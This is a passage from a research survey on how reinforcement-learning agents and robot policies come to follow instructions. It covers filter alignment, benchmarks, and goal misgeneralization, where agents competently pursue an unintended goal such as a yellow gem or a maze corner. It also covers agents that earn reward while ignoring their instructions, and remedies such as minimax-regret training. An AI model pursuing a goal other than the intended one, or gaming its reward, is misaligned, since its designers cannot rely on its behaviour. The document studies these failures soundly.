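Networks with more built-in structure have made some progress on these tests. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) reports that its network was the only one it compared that succeeded on the south-west test, and Qiu and colleagues put that network's score at about 12%. According to Spilsbury and colleagues, a modular network by Ruis and Lake did well on both adverb tests. But the researchers had already divided the problem for it by training separate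 modules for perception, navigation and other parts of the task, each on its own correct answers.

Large pretrained models can do better on SCAN, which has no grid. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) describes earlier work that solved SCAN by prompting a language model with 14 examples. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, transformers trained only on SCAN failed on longer sequences and new command templates.

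### Image filters that fit the grid

gSCAN gives networks a ready-made description of each square. An agent that learns from pixels first has to separate the squares. León and colleagues found that the size and spacing of the agent's image filters can determine whether it follows new instructions at all.

A convolutional filter moves across the image in steps of a fixed number of pixels, called the *stride*. Suppose a filter is eight pixels wide and has a stride of four. If each tile of the grid is eight pixels wide, the filter starts at the same two positions in every tile. If the tiles are nine pixels wide, these positions shift from tile to tile and repeat only every four tiles. The same object then produces different features in neighbouring tiles.

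León and colleagues call a network *weakly aligned* with a grid if the widths and strides of its filters divide the tile size exactly. It is *strongly aligned* if its final feature grid also has exactly one cell per tile. They do not explain why alignment helps, but one possible reason is that an object's features stay the same wherever the object is, which would make a new object easier to match with the instruction.

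The researchers compared four networks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, with tiles nine pixels wide. The first was a design often used for Atari games, and it was unaligned with this grid. The second was a ResNet, a deeper network whose layers have bypass connections, and it was weakly aligned. They designed the third to be strongly aligned. The fourth had the same design as the third, but its image filters kept their random starting values throughout training.

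All four learned from the same rewards. The agent received +1 for an object that satisfied the instruction, −1 for any other object, and a small penalty at each step. The smaller training condition had six objects and 42 instructions. Six of the instructions named an object, six used "not", and the other 30 offered a choice between two objects.

### Truthful and misleading instructions

An agent can earn reward on new instructions without following them. In these experiments, reaching a wrong object did not end the episode, so an agent could move quickly from one object to the next until it found the right one. In a map with two objects, an agent that visits them in arbitrary order always gets +1 for reaching the right object, and in half the episodes it loses 1 for reaching the wrong one first, so it averages 0.5 before step penalties.

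León and colleagues detected such agents with the two-object test described earlier, in which a truthful instruction points to the rewarded object and a misleading one to the penalized object. The agents had received only truthful instructions in training. An agent that ignores the words should earn the same reward with either instruction. The table shows the rewards for instructions with "not", as multiples of what a randomly moving agent earns.

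| Network | Six objects, truthful | Six objects, misleading | Twenty objects, truthful | Twenty objects, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari design, unaligned | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| ResNet, weakly aligned | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Strongly aligned | 2.20 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 0.14 |
| Strongly aligned, untrained filters | 2.23 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 0.94 |

With six training objects, the unaligned network earned 3.82 with truthful instructions and 3.81 with misleading ones, so it moved well but did not use the instructions. The strongly aligned network earned 2.20 with truthful instructions and 0.44 with misleading ones, which it followed closely enough to do worse than an agent moving at random. Its results varied considerably between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 for truthful instructions.

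The unaligned network ignored instructions both with and without "not", so negation was not its main problem. The network with untrained filters followed both kinds to some extent. Much of the benefit of alignment therefore seems to come from how the filters divide up the image rather than from the features they learn.

### Why reward alone can mislead

León and colleagues also measured ordinary reward on new objects, using only truthful instructions. After training with six objects, the unaligned network, which ignored the words, earned 2.87, while the strongly aligned one earned 1.80. With 20 objects, the unaligned network again earned more, 3.06 compared with 2.14 for the ResNet, even though the ResNet had learned to follow words.

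Speed probably explains part of this. In another test, a separate program broke longer instructions, such as getting wood and iron and then going to a workbench, into single steps. After training with six objects, the unaligned network needed an average of 26 actions per instruction, and the strongly aligned one needed 49. An agent that does not search for a particular object can take whichever object is nearest.

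A study that reports only average reward cannot show that its agents understood new instructions, even if they earn several times as much as a random agent. They must be compared with an agent that moves equally well but ignores the words. Researchers can make that comparison by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. They can also end the episode at the first object the agent reaches, as Chaplot and colleagues did, so that guessing has a known success rate. The problem extends beyond small grid worlds to some present-day robot policies, which move competently while ignoring their instructions.

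### How many examples negation needs

León and colleagues present their results as a challenge to those of Hill and colleagues, whose agent scored 40% on new negated instructions after practising "not" with six objects and needed 100 objects to reach 78%. In León and colleagues' experiments, six objects were enough for a strongly aligned network and 20 were enough for a ResNet.

León and colleagues attribute the difference to *checkpoint selection*, the choice of which saved version of a network to test. They kept the version that earned the most reward on a separate *validation set* of six objects, whereas Hill and colleagues did not use a validation set. León and colleagues' ResNet followed "not" only when they stopped its training early, as the earlier comparison of training lengths showed.

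León and colleagues' comparison does not fully explain Hill and colleagues' result. León and colleagues say they used the same ResNet as Hill and colleagues, but Hill and colleagues describe their own network as a plain one with three convolutional layers. The tasks also differed, because Hill and colleagues' agent received names rather than pictures.

León and colleagues' other setting, MiniGrid, is closer to that task. Its instructions came through a separate channel, and the agents learned to find all the objects by name but practised "not" with only some of them. The tiles were eight pixels wide, so the Atari design was weakly aligned here and the ResNet was unaligned. With six training objects, the Atari design earned 2.83 with truthful negated instructions and 0.44 with misleading ones, while the ResNet earned 3.02 and 2.97. With 20 objects, the ResNet earned 5.05 and 0.20, about the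 same as the strongly aligned network. Alignment therefore mattered most when the agents had few objects to learn from.

The count of six objects also leaves out the six in the validation set. The agents did not learn from these, but the researchers used them to choose which version to keep. Because they chose by reward, they could have kept a version that moved well but ignored the words over one that followed the words. Selecting for the largest difference in reward between truthful and misleading instructions would avoid this.

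The two groups agree that more objects help. León and colleagues found that increasing the number of objects from six to 20 made the ResNet start following negated instructions in both settings and widened the strongly aligned network's gap between truthful and misleading instructions.

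## Which feature a word or a reward attaches to when training leaves it open

In the tests described so far, training gave the agent evidence about what each word in a new instruction meant, but training can also leave a word's meaning open. If every object called "dax" is a black pencil, an agent earns full reward whether it treats "dax" as a word for the colour, the shape or the combination. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) created this situation in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* to see which feature the agent would associate with the word.

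### A word with two possible meanings

The experiment is based on one from developmental psychology. Young children who hear a new word for an unfamiliar object tend to assume that it refers to the object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture. In this version, an agent receives a single word and sees two objects in a 3D room. It gets a reward of +10 for bumping into the right object and −10 for the wrong one.

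The agent learned ordinary colour and shape words alongside the ambiguous ones. The target for a colour word could have any trained shape, and the target for a shape word any trained colour, so only one meaning of each word earned full reward. The target for "dax" was always a black pencil, and the agent saw neither black objects nor pencils in any other context, so a black fork or a blue pencil never appeared as a distractor.

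In the test, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It had never seen a fork or anything blue, so neither object was more familiar. Hill and colleagues ran 1,000 such episodes at each stage of training, and scored each choice +10 if it matched in shape and −10 if it matched in colour.

| Ordinary words learned alongside "dax" | Feature that guided the choice |
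|---|---|
| 8 colour words | Colour, strongly |
| 8 colour words and 8 shape words | Colour |
| 20 shape words | Shape |

The bias towards colour after equal numbers of colour and shape words is the most informative of these results, because the vocabulary favoured neither feature. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour won because it is directly present in the pixel values, whereas the network has to compute shape from patterns of pixels. They found some support for this when they let each word draw on any of the network's three image layers. Colour words drew mainly on the lower layers, and shape words made more use of the higher ones.

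Hill and colleagues also argue that the mix of trained words can override this advantage. Earlier research had found a shape bias in convolutional networks trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attribute that bias to the labels, since far more ImageNet categories depend on shape than on colour. However, their three conditions don't isolate the effect of the mix, because the total number of words also changed, from 8 to 16 to 20. A condition with 20 shape words and 8 colour words would have shown whether a large shape vocabulary is enough when colour words are also present.

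### A fixed goal with two possible descriptions

The same ambiguity arises when an agent has no instructions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the cases where the path to the gem did not run through the line.

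Langosco and colleagues present this as a possible case of *goal misgeneralization*, which is the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal other than the intended one, although the training reward was correct. It differs from an ordinary failure of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules without a goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation:

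p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to systems trained without reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable if it could learn the task there much faster than an untrained one. By this definition, an agent that avoids the red line because it cannot detect red lines may simply lack a skill.

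Whether the yellow-line agent made a mistake also depends on what its designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues say that it misgeneralized if it was meant to collect lines and not gems. But the reward didn't distinguish collecting lines from collecting yellow objects, because every line in training was yellow. "Dax" likewise has no correct meaning when training leaves open which feature it refers to.

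### Colour channels and random seeds

The agent's apparent preference for colour turned out to have a narrower cause. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze. They had noticed that the original test was biased because the program shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

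They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, in which an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. An agent on its way to one object still stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference.

Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem.

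Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the network receiving each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object has high values in the red and green grids but not in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find it from either the red or the green grid. The table shows what an agent that relied on only one of them would detect against a black background.

| Channel the agent relies on | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
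|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Looks the same as the training goal | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Invisible | Looks the same as the training goal |

When choosing between a yellow gem and a green line, an agent that relies on the red channel can detect only the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both, and the line looks exactly like the goal it learned. If it chooses the line, it is responding to shape, because the two objects are equally bright in that channel. The same training can therefore produce one agent that seems to follow colour and another that seems to follow shape, depending on which channel each happened to use.

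The background textures in the first tests were spread unevenly over the three color channels, which may be why red and green lines gave different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, and the red and green results became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

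If the channels explain the agents' choices, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because they barely detect the red line. The two preferences were clearly related across the 100 agents, but the first accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to detect the shape, with colour as a weaker influence.

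They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. Another did worse than an agent moving at random whenever both objects were lines, each visible in only one channel. Most experiments on instruction-following agents use three to five seeds per condition. With five seeds, the chance of including a run as rare as one in 512 is about 1%.

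### A shape preference and the effect of earlier goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) report a larger experiment that found the opposite preference. They trained 12 agents to reach an object in an eight-by-eight maze, one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which gave another 96 agents. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape.

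Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to a bias of convolutional networks towards shape, the explanation Hill and colleagues had rejected for ImageNet. All these experiments used convolutional networks, so the type of network cannot by itself determine which feature an agent favours. How the objects are drawn and what else the agent learns must also matter. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single agent.

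The agents chose fairly consistently, even though training had never required them to choose between two goals. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

An agent's earlier goals also affected which features it pursued. The agent kept some of its preference for the first goal's features after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed a weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than it would have otherwise.

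Brown and Young built a simple model of this process. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value, v, is the sum of the contributions from its colour and shape. When the only alternative is to reach nothing, the agent goes to the object with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training on a goal raises the goal's value to a set level and divides the increase between its features, depending on each feature's *salience*, s, which reflects how readily the network learns to pursue it.

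Suppose that an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross. In the simplest case, where learning about one feature has no effect on others, the model gives these values:

value of a blue cross = s_shape² / (s_shape² + s_colour²) × value of the red cross

value of a red ring = s_colour² / (s_shape² + s_colour²) × value of the red cross

If shape is twice as salient as colour, the blue cross gets 80% of the red cross's value and the red ring gets 20%. Training rewarded both features equally, so the difference comes entirely from the network.

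In the model, an earlier goal can also limit how much value a new feature gains. If the two features are equally salient and the target value is 1, training on a red ring gives "red" and "ring" a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it starts at 0.5 because it is red, and its two features split the remaining 0.5. "Red" rises to 0.75 and "cross" reaches only 0.25, half of what it would have reached if the agent had trained on the red cross from the start.

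Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one goal, and it then predicted the choices of agents with two goals better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

### The same task with and without words

Words might help an agent to separate features such as colour and shape, since a phrase like "red square" names them separately. Hill and colleagues (2019) tested this with a grid task that an agent could do with or without an instruction. The grid contained eight objects, four of one colour and shape and four of another. In each episode, the program chose one of the two types as correct and gave the agent +1 for each object of that type it collected. The episode ended when the agent had collected all four or picked up one of the wrong type.

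With an instruction such as "red square", an agent could collect all four red squares every time. Without words, it had to guess the first object. If it guessed right, it could collect the other three of that type, so the best possible average was 2. For a fair comparison, Hill and colleagues counted only the episodes in which the first object was correct. They trained the agents on half of the colour-shape combinations and tested them on the other half. The two types in a grid differed in colour or shape, but never both.

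Both agents did substantially better than chance on the new combinations. The agent without words did somewhat worse, but it was behind by a similar amount on the training combinations, and the gap became negligible with more training. Hill and colleagues conclude that language may not play a significant role in their agents' generalization and is certainly not the only cause of it.

An agent could beat chance here without using both features. After a correct first object, three right objects and four wrong ones remain, so an agent that then collected at random would get 0.6 more on average before hitting a wrong one, for a total of 1.6 out of 4. Without words, an agent that matched only colour would get 4 when the types differed in colour and 1.6 when they differed in shape, or 2.8 on average if both cases were equally common. Hill and colleagues give the results as learning curves and do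 not report the two cases separately.

For the agent without words, the first reward served the same purpose as an instruction, because it showed which type was correct. The agent then only had to find more objects that looked the same, which it could do by comparing whole objects, without representing colour and shape separately. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can pick out the right type from an example as well as from a name. The yellow-line agents had no comparable information, because their goal never changed.

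### Explanations that name one feature

Language had a much larger effect when agents learned to produce it. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a grid. In one experiment, the odd object in training differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture, while those three matched in all of these features, so an agent could succeed by using any one of them.

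In the test, one of four objects had a unique colour, another a unique shape, another a unique texture, and the last had no unique feature. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

Some of the agents also learned to predict short explanations during training. When such an agent stood next to an object, it had to predict a description of the object, and after choosing one it had to predict why the choice was right or wrong. For a correct choice, the explanation might be that the object was the only one with horizontal stripes. Each agent's explanations mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. They did not change the reward, and the agent did not receive them as input, so it could take the test without them.

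| Feature | Agents without explanations that chose by this feature | Agents that chose by this feature when explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The figures are shares of test episodes, averaged over three agents per condition. Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, as the "dax" agents did after training on equal numbers of colour and shape words. Explanations about texture led agents to choose by texture, which they otherwise did less often than if they had picked among the four objects at random.

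The difference came from the error in predicting the explanations, since the reward was the same for all three features. The uniquely coloured object was always the uniquely textured one, but the pairing of particular colours and textures changed between episodes. An agent therefore couldn't predict "horizontal-striped" from the colour and had to represent texture itself. The explanation given after each choice then linked the unique texture to being correct.

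This resembles the auxiliary objectives that helped agents learn words, where another training signal singled out a concept and reward tied behaviour to it. Lampinen and colleagues found that the form of the language mattered. In their main odd-one-out task, agents did not benefit from receiving the explanations as input or from predicting randomly chosen explanations unrelated to the scene. Spending half of the training episodes on simple instructions, such as "red" for choosing the red object, did not help either.

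The main task also shows that agents can fail to learn a feature from reward even when training separates it from the others. The odd object was unique in only one feature, which varied between episodes, and it shared each of its other features with one other object. An agent that used only colour would therefore fail whenever the odd object was unique in shape. Agents with explanations succeeded 91% of the time in the grid and 93% in a 3D room, compared with 62% and 30% for agents without them. In the grid, the agents without explanations mastered episodes that depended on position and partly learned those that depended on colour, but barely learned shape or texture. They made some progress on shape and texture when the researchers removed the episodes that depended on the easier features.

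In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues let agents create the evidence they needed to work out which feature counted. Each episode had four trials, and the same single feature counted in all of them. In the first three trials no object was unique, but the agent could change the colour, shape or texture of one object and then pick one up. It got a reward only if the object it picked up was unique in the feature that counted. In the last trial, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, and the agent had to choose the one that was unique in the feature that counted.

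Agents that had learned to predict explanations succeeded in 97% of the easier episodes and 91% of the harder ones. The others succeeded in about 24% of both, which is no better than guessing. At test time, the successful agents could work out which feature counted only from the rewards in their own experiments. They could do this because they could first separate the features from one another.

### Training episodes that separate the features

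Reward can favour one rule over another only if the two sometimes earn different amounts. For example, if every training maze contains one yellow line and nothing else, an agent that goes to yellow things earns the same reward as one that goes to lines, and more training of the same kind cannot favour either rule. If the rules lead to different outcomes in a share α of the episodes, and the wrong rule earns C less on average in those episodes, its average reward over all episodes is lower by αC.

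An instruction-following agent gets these episodes when a distractor shares one attribute with the target, such as a red hat beside a red ice lolly. For each one-word rule, α is 50% with an even mix of such distractors, but only about 9% when the program picks distractors at random from all the other pairings. α was zero for "dax".

Designers could also add such episodes for a fixed goal, for instance by putting yellow gems in the training mazes and rewarding only the line, but they would have to anticipate the confusion. When instructions vary, the red ice lolly is the target in one episode and the distractor in another, so the program produces many of these comparisons without anyone planning them. It does so only for features that the instructions distinguish. If every pencil in the simulator has the same length, no instruction in this vocabulary will separate "pencil" from "object of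 that length".

A few separating episodes may not be enough to rule out an unintended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed this for agents with a fixed goal in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training level *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for an unintended goal would do badly there by the true reward. Suppose total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the unintended goal but does perfectly in all other levels then loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops somewhat short of the best possible policy. If it stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with a policy that pursues the unintended goal. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

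The share of training levels that must separate the two features varies between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end and often ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading cue was a dish that the cheese usually lay on, it was enough to have the cheese off the dish in about 1% of levels.

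The episodes that separate the features also have to differ enough from the rest. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

Shah and colleagues found a similar problem when the moments that would separate two features come too late in an episode for training to include them. Their agent was rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later period, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

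Designers often do not know which levels are distinguishing, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that find them automatically. These use *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the current policy gets:

regret(policy, level) = best possible reward in the level − reward the policy earns there

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is not. Training that concentrates on the levels with the highest regret will therefore concentrate on those where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved a guarantee for an ideal version of this method. The policy can see the whole level, so a perfect policy would have zero regret everywhere. If a policy's regret is at most ε in the worst case, its average regret is also at most ε on any mixture of levels, including one of only distinguishing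 levels.

The practical methods store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all these methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it worked in all three environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

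The best possible reward in a level is usually unknown, so the program estimates it from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. This failed in a game where the agent collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, while the distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward in the distinguishing levels by chance. The program underestimated how much better the agent could do in them, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

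These methods also require that distinguishing levels exist and that the reward in those rare levels is correct. When none of the original levels were distinguishing, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create some, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not use instructions in words, but applying the same approach to them could mean choosing the distractors that an agent most often mistakes for the target.

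## Whether present-day robot policies follow the words or the scene

Most current robot policies that take instructions are vision-language-action models. They start from a network that can already connect words with images, so they do not learn their words through reward, and they usually learn to move by imitating demonstrations. Such a policy may be able to match the word "bowl" to a bowl in an image before it ever controls an arm, but learning to move may or may not train it to use that ability when it acts.

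### How a vision-language-action model works

OpenVLA, an open-source model that Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, uses the basic design. Two pretrained image networks convert the camera image into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the format a language model uses for pieces of words. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, takes these tokens and the instruction and outputs a movement as if it were text. For each number in the movement command, such as how far the gripper should travel sideways, OpenVLA divides the usual range into 256 equal steps and gives each step its own token, so for a range of ten centimetres, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres.

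The model learns from recordings of a robot doing tasks, each with an instruction attached. Training makes the recorded movement a at each moment more probable, given the image v and the instruction ℓ:

loss = −Σ log π(aₜ | vₜ, ℓ)

The model does not act during this training, and it receives no reward.

Other models, including π0.5 and GR00T, produce smoother movements with an *action expert*, a second network that reads the vision-language network's features and generates continuous commands. The action expert starts from random weights, and in its training data a long series of images and movements shares a single instruction. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the action expert therefore learns to predict movements from the image alone, and that training then passes its errors back into the vision-language network and damages what that network had learned about language.

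### Scenes that give the task away

People who record demonstrations often repeat one task many times in one scene. Suppose a robot trains at two tables, each with a mug on the left and a bowl on the right. At the white table the instruction is always "pick up the mug", and at the wooden table it is always "pick up the bowl". Once the policy has recognized the table, the instruction adds nothing:

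p(reach left | white table, "pick up the mug") = p(reach left | white table) = 1

The general form is p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v). Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive it from Bayes' rule:

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

If the image determines the instruction, p(ℓ | v) is 1. Knowing the movement too cannot make the instruction more certain, so p(ℓ | a, v) is also 1 and only p(a | v) remains. Lian and colleagues also express this as a limit on the information that the instruction and the movement can share given the image. The limit is H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is zero bits at the two tables, and would be one bit if each table had both instructions equally often.

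The equation describes the training data. Several rules fit the same demonstrations, so the equation does not determine what the policy will do when someone asks for the bowl at the white table.

| What selects the movement | Both training tasks | "Pick up the bowl" at the white table | "Pick up the bowl" at the wooden table, with mug and bowl swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Correct | Takes the mug | Takes the mug |
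| The instruction | Correct | Correct | Takes the mug |
| The named object's place in the scene | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The policy of Xing and colleagues that chose its task from the camera position followed the first rule.

Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy can do without words by hiding the instruction during both training and testing. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also used LIBERO, but they took three policies trained with instructions and hid the instruction only during testing. When given instructions, these policies succeeded between 94% and 97% of the time on average.

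| LIBERO tasks | Lian and colleagues' model, with instructions | Same model, hidden in training and test | OpenVLA-OFT, hidden in test | π0, hidden in test | π0.5, hidden in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

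The Goal tasks are the exception because all ten take place in the same scene. A policy that always carried out the same task perfectly, whatever the instruction, would succeed 10% of the time, and three of the four policies had almost exactly that success rate without instructions. With instructions, Lian and colleagues' model reached 97.4% on the same tasks, so these models do learn to use words when their demonstrations require it.

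If a policy trained without instructions still succeeds, the benchmark can be solved without them, but a policy trained with instructions might still use them. Hiding the instructions only at test time shows how much such a policy depends on them. By that measure, OpenVLA-OFT barely uses the instruction outside the Goal tasks, while π0 either relies on it heavily or handles a blank instruction badly.

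Results on real recordings are less extreme. On two large collections of robot data, Lian and colleagues' model without words had a prediction error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with words. They call these errors comparable, although the first is more than 50% larger. In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the model without words almost never succeeded, while a standard model of the same design succeeded 55.2% of the time.

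### A familiar scene with a different instruction

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to test whether robot policies follow the words or the scene. It keeps the room layouts from LIBERO but gives the robot a different task that is also possible there, much as León and colleagues' misleading instructions pointed an agent away from the rewarded object. Of the benchmark's 50 tasks, 15 name an object that had only been part of the background, 10 name a different object to move, 10 require a longer series of steps with new targets, and 15 involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data.

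A robot can fail such a task because it reaches for the wrong object or because it cannot handle the right one. Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot carried out the task it had learned in that scene.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the instruction | Completed the scene's original task |
|---|---|---|---|
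| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with guidance | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 with guidance | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 with guidance | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Without the guidance that Fang and colleagues propose as a remedy, all three policies completed the old task far more often than the one they were told to do. The familiar object seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers removed it from the scenes with background targets, average success rose from 20% to 40%, and the robot touched the named object in 64% of trials, up from 39%. Some of that gain could have come from having one fewer wrong object to reach for.

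The guidance compares two predictions for the same image, one from the normal policy and one from a policy that receives no instruction. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the policy would move 10 centimetres to the left without an instruction and 4 centimetres to the left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 6 centimetres to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value Fang and colleagues used for π0 and π0.5, the arm moves 1 centimetre to the left. With ω = 3, their value for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 8 centimetres to the right. Larger values of ω make the policy follow the instruction more but move less accurately.

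This method needs no new demonstrations, but it can only amplify whatever influence the words already have. If the instruction does not change the movement, the correction is zero. That may be why OpenVLA-OFT still completed only 2.1% of the instructions. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, guidance raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues also tried randomly omitting the instruction during fine-tuning, a common way to get both predictions from one network. After this, π0.5 touched the named object in 9.5% of trials on the tasks with background targets, down from 39.3%. The examples without instructions had further trained it to predict movements from the scene alone.

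### Instructions that call up a familiar movement

A robot can respond to the words and still do the wrong task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes. It did the scene's original task in 52% of trials and another task it had been trained on in 15%. Counting mixtures of the two, it repeated trained behaviour in 69%. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved without a coherent aim in only 4%. Switches to another trained task were common in the Goal scene, where training had paired ten instructions with ten movements. There the words did affect which movement the robot chose, but a new instruction often led it to repeat one from training.

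Swapping the positions of two objects without changing the instruction exposes this rule, as in the last column of the two-table example. The standard π0.5 succeeded in 96% of ordinary trials but only 27% of swapped trials, averaged over the four sets of LIBERO tasks. GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell from 93% to 1%.

The robots were still responding to what they saw, not replaying fixed movements. When Chen and colleagues moved a target by ten centimetres, π0.5 followed it. In nine trials they swapped two objects and also shifted them, and each time the arm tracked the object that had taken the target's place, so it had selected the object by its position instead of by name.

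Chen and colleagues also looked for this choice inside the network. For 45 trials in which π0.5 had switched to another Goal task, they compared its internal features with those that each of the ten trained instructions produced for the same image. The closest match was the instruction for the task the robot carried out in 34 trials, while similarity of wording alone identified that task in 22. In a second experiment, they replaced the features with ones from a different task while the robot was moving. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 trials without the replacement. The substituted features also contained information about the other task's image, so this effect does not come from the words alone.

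A policy that ties movements to exact instructions can also fail when the wording changes but the task does not. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested three policies on LIBERO-Para, an existing benchmark that rewords the ten Goal instructions.

| Policy | Original wording | New wording | New wording, after re-binding |
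|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

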